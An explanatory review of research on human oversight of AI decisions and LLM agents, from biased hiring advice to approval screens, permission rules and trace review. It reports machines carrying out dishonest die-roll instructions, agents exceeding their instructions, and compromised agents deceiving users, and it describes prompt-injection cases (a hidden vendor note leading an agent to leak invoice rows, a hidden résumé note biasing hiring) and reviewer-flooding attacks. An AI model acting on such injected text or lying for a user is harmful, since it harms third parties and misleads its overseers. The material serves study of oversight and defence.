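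With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. Accounts of the discriminatory AI's effect differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that this AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The results section of the longer report says only that it reduced discrimination against men, and describes a reversal among male professionals. The claim that it led to discrimination against women is therefore best supported for decisions made by men.

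The discriminatory AI also reduced Italians' chances, including with Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against them when deciding alone. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians. It gave them no reason to favour Germans, but they could still see each applicant's nationality and choose accordingly.

The researchers correctly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but it probably reduced it. Gender was one of the discriminatory AI's most important criteria, so an employer who hired strictly by its grades would presumably have disadvantaged women far more than these professionals did. By mostly ignoring the AI, the professionals reduced the effect of its bias but also lost whatever useful information it had.

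The professionals' own standards were not neutral either. Before making any choices, they rated how important each characteristic was to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Asking the question may have made these look like acceptable criteria. Still, those who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, with or without an AI.

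The conference paper concludes that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. The evidence for this is mixed, because the longer report says in one passage that the AI's preference for Germans influenced Italian professionals more than German ones, and says the opposite in another.

### Could accurate advice make bias more precise?

The researchers also tested the economist Khan's argument that even an unbiased AI might help people discriminate. Suppose a woman would do a job at quality 7 and a man at quality 6. The manager favors men and will hire the woman only if she looks at least 2 points better. An accurate AI shows a gap of 1, so he hires the man. Without the AI, he might wrongly rate the woman at 8 and the man at 5, and so hire her.

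In general, a biased manager hires the woman when

$$\hat q_F - \hat q_M \ge b$$

where $\hat q_F$ and $\hat q_M$ are his estimates of the two applicants' quality and $b$ is the extra quality he demands from a woman. If her real advantage is smaller than $b$, she gets the job only when he misjudges it. Better information removes that chance. If her real advantage is larger than $b$, better information helps her, so whether an accurate AI harms women overall depends on how the applicants compare.

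If Khan's mechanism had been at work, the professionals' stated preferences should have influenced their choices more when they had an AI. The researchers found no consistent sign of this. But the professionals followed the AI so little that it can hardly have sharpened their estimates. The danger may therefore be greater where people follow the advice more.

### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them, all Italian, later joined group workshops. Many said they would put their company's interests and instructions before their own doubts about fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

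Such a supervisor may recognise the bias and have a working override button but choose not to use it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the supervisor has the power and knowledge to intervene but lacks fitting intentions. The choice experiment could not show how much this matters in practice, because the professionals were choosing for their own earnings and had no employer to please.

The interviewees were happy to use AI for processing data, more hesitant to let it guide decisions, and least willing to trust it to judge a candidate's personal qualities. They believed they were better at judging individual circumstances and seeing how characteristics fit together, but their choices in the experiment were no better than chance. The experiment was not a fair test of their expertise, because they had no CVs and never met the applicants. The "interview score" they saw came from a questionnaire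 about motivation and self-confidence. A better test would give them the information they use at work and check whether they choose better than the software without discriminating more.

They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In lending and hiring, feedback comes late and covers only the applicants who were accepted. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but never learns whether someone it turned down would have done so. A loan officer who wrongly distrusts Italians may therefore go years without seeing evidence against the belief.

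Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations monitor both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions for bias, and require people to explain their overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to explain overrides can deter people from making them. To avoid this, an employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions.

Experts at another workshop questioned whether removing gender and nationality is enough to make an AI fair, since other characteristics can stand in for them. The fair AI still favoured people with high incomes, for example, and would disadvantage women if they earned less on average. The researchers had first tried reweighting the training data to counteract both biases, but this did not protect gender and nationality well enough at the same time. "Fair" in this experiment therefore means only that the AI did not use those two characteristics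 directly.

### Does the law presume a skill that people lack?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticises such policies for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that they often can't. Requiring human oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Green would rely mainly on institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify using an algorithm before adopting it and show that the proposed human supervision works.

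The Joint Research Centre's results support the criticism, since professionals told that their AI discriminated followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues agree that institutions need to do more, but point out that institutions can fail too. The interviews show how an employer whose unwritten rules favour certain applicants may review and approve software that also favours them.

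Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, lists accountability and empathy among the dimensions of fairness that oversight can serve. An applicant who is refused a loan may reasonably want a person to hear her case and answer for the decision, even a person no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep someone available for appeals, but a weaker reason to have someone check every recommendation for bias, because checking for bias requires a skill that Green doubts people have.

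Another reply is that ambiguous cases need human judgement, as HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending. A loan officer may learn something that isn't in the software's data, such as that an applicant's income fell because of an illness that is now over. But ambiguity also gives personal preferences more influence. When two applicants look equally good, a slight preference for one nationality is enough to decide between them.

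Green's criticism and the experiment also leave open whether professionals could learn to recognise discriminatory advice by practising on cases with known problems and getting feedback. To account for this, the AI Act could require evidence that a system's overseers reduce unfair decisions.

### Asking a machine to misreport a die roll

The professionals knew that discrimination might be wrong but had no instructions to write. People who use AI agents often do, and the form of the instruction can affect how honest they are. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with tasks in which cheating paid. In one of them, a person could profit by reporting a higher die roll than the one observed. Participants delegated the report to a machine in one of several ways:

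- *Explicit rules*: the person states what the machine should report. To cheat, someone has to specify the lie, for example by telling it to report a 6 when the die shows a 2.
- *Example data*: the person chooses data from which the machine learns how to report. To cheat, someone picks data in which the reports are higher than the rolls.
- *Goal setting*: the person tells the machine how far to prioritise profit or honesty, and the machine works out what to report.
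- *Plain language*: the person writes instructions to a large language model in their own words.

People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine example data or a goal, which let them induce dishonesty without telling it what to do. This was true whether delegation was optional or mandatory. The mandatory version rules out the explanation that dishonest people are more likely to use a machine.

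Vague instructions may make cheating easier. Someone who chooses "profit" never has to write down a false number, and may find it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. They can also tell themselves that the machine decided how to earn the money, and tell anyone who complains that they never asked it to lie. Instructions in everyday language allow the same evasions. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

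The difference between the interfaces does not show which of these reasons matters most. An experimenter could find out by showing people a preview before they confirm a goal, such as "With this setting, the machine will report a 6 every time." If people cheat because the setting spares them from thinking about the lie, the preview should make them more honest. If they mainly want to be able to deny responsibility to others, the preview should reduce cheating only when someone else can see that they read it.

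### Agents that refuse

People giving instructions in plain language did not always request more cheating from machines than from human agents. But Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 people in 100 ask their agent to lie. If human agents refuse half of these requests, 10 lies result. If machines refuse only one in ten, 18 lies result, even though the people giving the instructions are no less honest. An organisation that replaces clerks with software may therefore lose a check on its managers that it was unaware of.

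The researchers reduced the machines' compliance by adding guardrails, meaning instructions that prohibited cheating. These usually did not eliminate compliance, even though they were specific to the task. To use them more widely, a designer would have to foresee how people might ask for dishonesty in each task. Newer language models may refuse more or fewer requests than the models in the experiments did.

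On Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition, a machine that obeys every dishonest instruction fails the condition, even though it is in one sense under perfect human control, because it responds to what motivates its user and not to good reasons. A machine that refuses to lie gives its user less control but may respond better to other people's reasons for wanting honest reports.

### Instructing beforehand and supervising during the task

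Köbis and colleagues studied the instructions people give a machine before it acts, rather than how people supervise it as it acts. Their participants were in much the same position as the health professionals in the autonomous triage design, who answered questions about their values and then could not overrule the agent. The hiring and lending professionals made every decision themselves while looking at a particular pair of applicants.

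Someone who instructs a machine beforehand can affect thousands of decisions with one setting, without seeing whom they will harm. A supervisor who sees each false report must knowingly let it stand in order to cheat. That might make cheating less comfortable, or it might make it easier, because the supervisor only has to do nothing. We can't tell which from the die-roll results, because they concern only the instruction. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same goal-setting interface and letting half of them review and correct each report before it counts.

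The same person often instructs the software and approves its recommendations. A manager might tell hiring software to find candidates who "fit the team", then approve its shortlist one name at a time. If the team is mostly men, the software may learn to prefer men, though nobody asked it to. The manager can then accept each recommendation as the machine's choice. An investigator would find nothing unusual in a log of approvals and overrides, and would also need the original instruction and the shortlist that a more precise instruction would have produced.

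## Approving what language-model agents do

Some hiring software only proposes a shortlist and leaves the manager to act on it. A language-model agent can also email the candidates and change their records. It acts by calling *tools*, such as a browser, a mail program or a code interpreter, often dozens of times in one task. Any of these calls might expose personal data or mislead someone, so companies that build agents give users several ways to supervise them.

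### What the supervisor sees and can still undo

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send email and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the message would give the auditor the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

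| Form of supervision | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Any planned step, but not steps the agent adds later |
| Approving each action | The next tool call | That call, but not what led up to it |
| Watching a live trace | A running record of the agent's steps, often beside its screen | Nothing, unless the supervisor also interrupts |
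| Interrupting | Whatever the trace shows at that moment | The steps that have not happened yet |
| Reviewing afterwards | The result and the whole record | Changes to files that have a backup, but not a message someone has read |

The invoice plan would have looked harmless because the agent had not yet read the vendor's note. The request to send the file also looks harmless. Someone watching the trace could notice the agent copying the raw rows, if they knew it mattered. A reviewer could find this later, with more time, but the auditor would already have the data.

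Some products combine several forms of supervision. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for agents that use a browser, lets people edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check a final summary. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Much of the developers' supervision therefore took place before the agent acted.

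### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much an approval screen should show. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty people used each of four screens:

- The *conventional* screen gave a short description of the action.
- The *exact action* screen added details such as the file and the recipient.
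- The *log* screen added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The *ledger* screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not tell people whether this broke the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
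|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts in a ledger may have helped further. The ledger's adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain of causes.

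The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. In the error model, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the conventional screen to 1.8 with the ledger, meaning people got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, meaning they also became more willing to refuse. These changes offset each other in that review would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 15% of requests were unsafe, whichever of the four screens people used.

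Real agents presumably make unsafe requests far less often than that. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those using the ledger would stop about 3 more unsafe requests than those using the conventional screen, but would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. The ledger could still be worthwhile if each unsafe request leaked a hospital's records. But people who rarely saw a violation would probably refuse less often, so both numbers would shrink.

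### Rules that people write for themselves

Alternatively, people can decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks they had assigned and 7 went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions automatically and left the other 10 for the person to decide, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

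People who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, the lowest rate of any group. People who approved every action blocked 60%, and people with the AI filter blocked 54%. The difference from approving every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the AI filter was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves did little harm. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under "allow", and people approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

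| Unrequested action | Approved, every action reviewed | Approved, AI filter | Approved, own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", because the others never saw the request. It therefore excludes anyone who chose "never" for private information, which makes the remaining people look more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who set rules let 60% of all unrequested actions go ahead, whether by rule or by prompt, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. People who had asked for a prompt may have taken its arrival as a sign that their safeguard was working, and then examined the request less carefully.

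People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed their decisions. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but setting the rules took time, and total time was not reliably lower (129 seconds compared with 142). Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the group with the weakest protection.

Two features of the study weaken its conclusions. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, because the group was too small. Also, actions outside the assigned task aren't always unwelcome. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. Reading private messages to help plan a trip is harder to defend, particularly because the people who wrote them had no say.

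The AI filter's result is also a reason to be cautious about selective handover. Seven of the ten actions this filter passed on to people deserved refusal, yet these people refused them no more often than people who saw all 18 actions.

### Manipulative websites

Websites can mislead agents as well as people. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns, and tested six agents on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general language models connected to a browser, were each misled by six of the 16. OpenAI's Operator, a product built for browsing, avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user in the other five.

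When the agents avoided a trick, it was seldom because they had recognised it. GPT-4o got past an emotionally manipulative page because it picked the first reasonably priced item. Recognising a trick did not always protect the agents either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it.

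Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, so every figure below for a single pattern comes from about 10 to 12 people. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about manipulation. Supervisors watched a recording of Operator that showed its written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

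| Dark pattern | People alone avoided it | People supervising Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Averaged over all 16 patterns, people avoided the pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show improvement in ten, a decline in two, and no change in the other four, where avoidance was 100% in both conditions.

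Much of the improvement was probably due to the agent. The first five rows of the table are the patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask in the earlier test. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, it would have avoided the other 11 without supervision, and a supervisor could have helped only with the first five. On those five, people did better when supervising the agent than when working alone, avoiding the trick 54% of the time compared with 33%, but they still went along with it in nearly half the cases.

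The researchers attribute the gain to caution. Supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they had not identified a trick. Every site contained a dark pattern, so a supervisor who skipped every task would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show how many purchases on sites without dark patterns such caution would have stopped.

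Supervision also narrowed people's attention mainly to what the agent had selected, so they missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Eight people described switching between the two panels, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention than the ratings.

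### When the agent deceives its user

These imitation websites would mostly have harmed the user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also included tasks that could harm other people. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, in nine scenarios from hiring to healthcare. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice, which disadvantaged the other applicants.

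Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise risks from AI. In some scenarios, experts did worse than other people. The most effective warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to verify.

Hossain's volunteers did far better than Li's participants, refusing between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests. The tasks differed in many ways, but it seems especially important that Hossain's volunteers had the job of approving or refusing requests, half of which were unsafe, while Li's participants were trying to get their work done and had little reason to suspect the agent. Everyday users are more like Li's participants. There are still few controlled experiments on privacy, deception or harm to others, and none of those described here measured harm to a real third party.

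### Reading the trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies of how people check the work of the agent Magentic-UI. In the first, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

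The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In the last study, a new interface based on these results helped people find errors faster. It did not meaningfully affect their accuracy, and people who missed an error with it were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface.

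Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A process that looks reasonable can therefore hide a mistake in one step, as the invoice agent's would have. The last study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and none of its tasks was morally loaded. Still, a designer who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new interface a clear success.

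### Approval fatigue

Companies that sell agents have much more data on everyday use than academic researchers do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission. Anthropic describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This resembles the vigilance decrement, except that an agent's user responds to frequent prompts instead of watching a screen where little happens.

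Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% figure doesn't prove fatigue. Incident reports are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent run everything without asking, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Someone who approves a setup script, for example, approves whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes well.

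Anthropic's auto mode uses an AI classifier to decide most approvals. In the company's own test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who had switched off approval, but not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Are experienced users inattentive or selective?

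Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

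Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, by letting them work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same data more cautiously, pointing out that experienced users give agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

Part of the rise in interruptions may come from having fewer prompts. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when asked, whereas someone who has turned off the prompts can only interrupt. If each turn contained three prompts and new users refused 7% of them, they would refuse something in about 20% of turns. A user who switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9% of turns would then be intervening less than before. The figure of three prompts is invented, but the published data do not rule this out.

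Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These interruptions steer the work towards what the user wants, and few of them clearly protect anyone else.

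Other evidence is mixed. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Selective supervisors might be expected to be more involved in complex tasks, though approving every step of a long task is hardly practical. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to whether people caught silent defects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the apparent risk and their trust in it, but also on time and fatigue. Watching more closely when the risk is high is selective supervision, whereas ceasing to watch because of tiredness is inattention.

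Anthropic's data fit the selective account reasonably well for the quality of code, which people can test before they release it, but they provide little evidence about harm to others. To settle the question, a company would have to compare the hits and false alarms of new and experienced users. Anthropic warns that the shift may look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

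### The reduced-supervision paradox

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the better an agent works unattended, the more its users depend on the people and systems around it. They call this the *reduced-supervision paradox*. A person who watches each step can stop a bad one, but when that person stops watching, somebody or something else must limit what the agent may do, record what it did, halt it in time, check the result and repair the damage. If a company supplies only the record, users have to discover and prove errors themselves, when it may be too late to intervene.

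They propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. A *checkpoint* is a place where a person or a rule can stop the action, and *contestation* means that someone the action affects can challenge it. An agent might follow company policy and keep a perfect log when it cancels another passenger's booking, but neither helps that passenger if nobody tells her which action caused the cancellation or whom to ask for a correction.

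Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent uses tools, and 37 described how the system records its actions. Only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were, and only 4 made clear whether the checking was independent of the agent. Two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one explained how to contest a decision.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, whose authors often had no customers and so no reason to describe a complaints procedure. Companies may also have controls they do not publish. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that the audit shows only what is publicly visible, and they have no data from users or people affected by agents. The paradox is therefore an argument about where checking has to happen, and the audit does not establish that checking fails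 to happen.

Experiments with users support part of the argument. In Hossain's study, people approved about a third of the unsafe requests even though the log contained every fact needed to spot a violation. So a complete record was not enough to ensure control, even when people read it before the agent acted.

### Thirty thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each takes one action a minute. At 33 seconds per review, the median time with the ledger screen, checking every action would require 16,500 people working at once. If they did as well as Hossain's volunteers, they would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe actions, and people reviewing all day would probably do worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer too many requests can make a system less safe than sending fewer. It also warns of flooding attacks, in which an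 attacker buries a harmful request among many others.

Shi and DiFranzo would place checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect people other than the user. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for other companies' agents are irreversible. At that rate, the 30,000 agents would produce 240 irreversible actions a minute. Reviewing them would occupy about 132 people, which is a large but feasible staff.

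Software can make some of these decisions without a person. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic gate that blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or that it could not assess. With one of the two agents they tested, successful attacks fell from 52 in 120 to 6, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending people the cases the monitor can't assess, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

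Reversibility is an imperfect guide to which actions need a person's approval. It works in the invoice example because copying the rows is reversible and sending them is not, so a reviewer who sees the file's history at the moment of sending can still prevent the leak. But software would probably class cancelling an airline booking as reversible, since the airline can restore it within seconds, even though restoring it doesn't undo the harm to a passenger who has already missed her flight.
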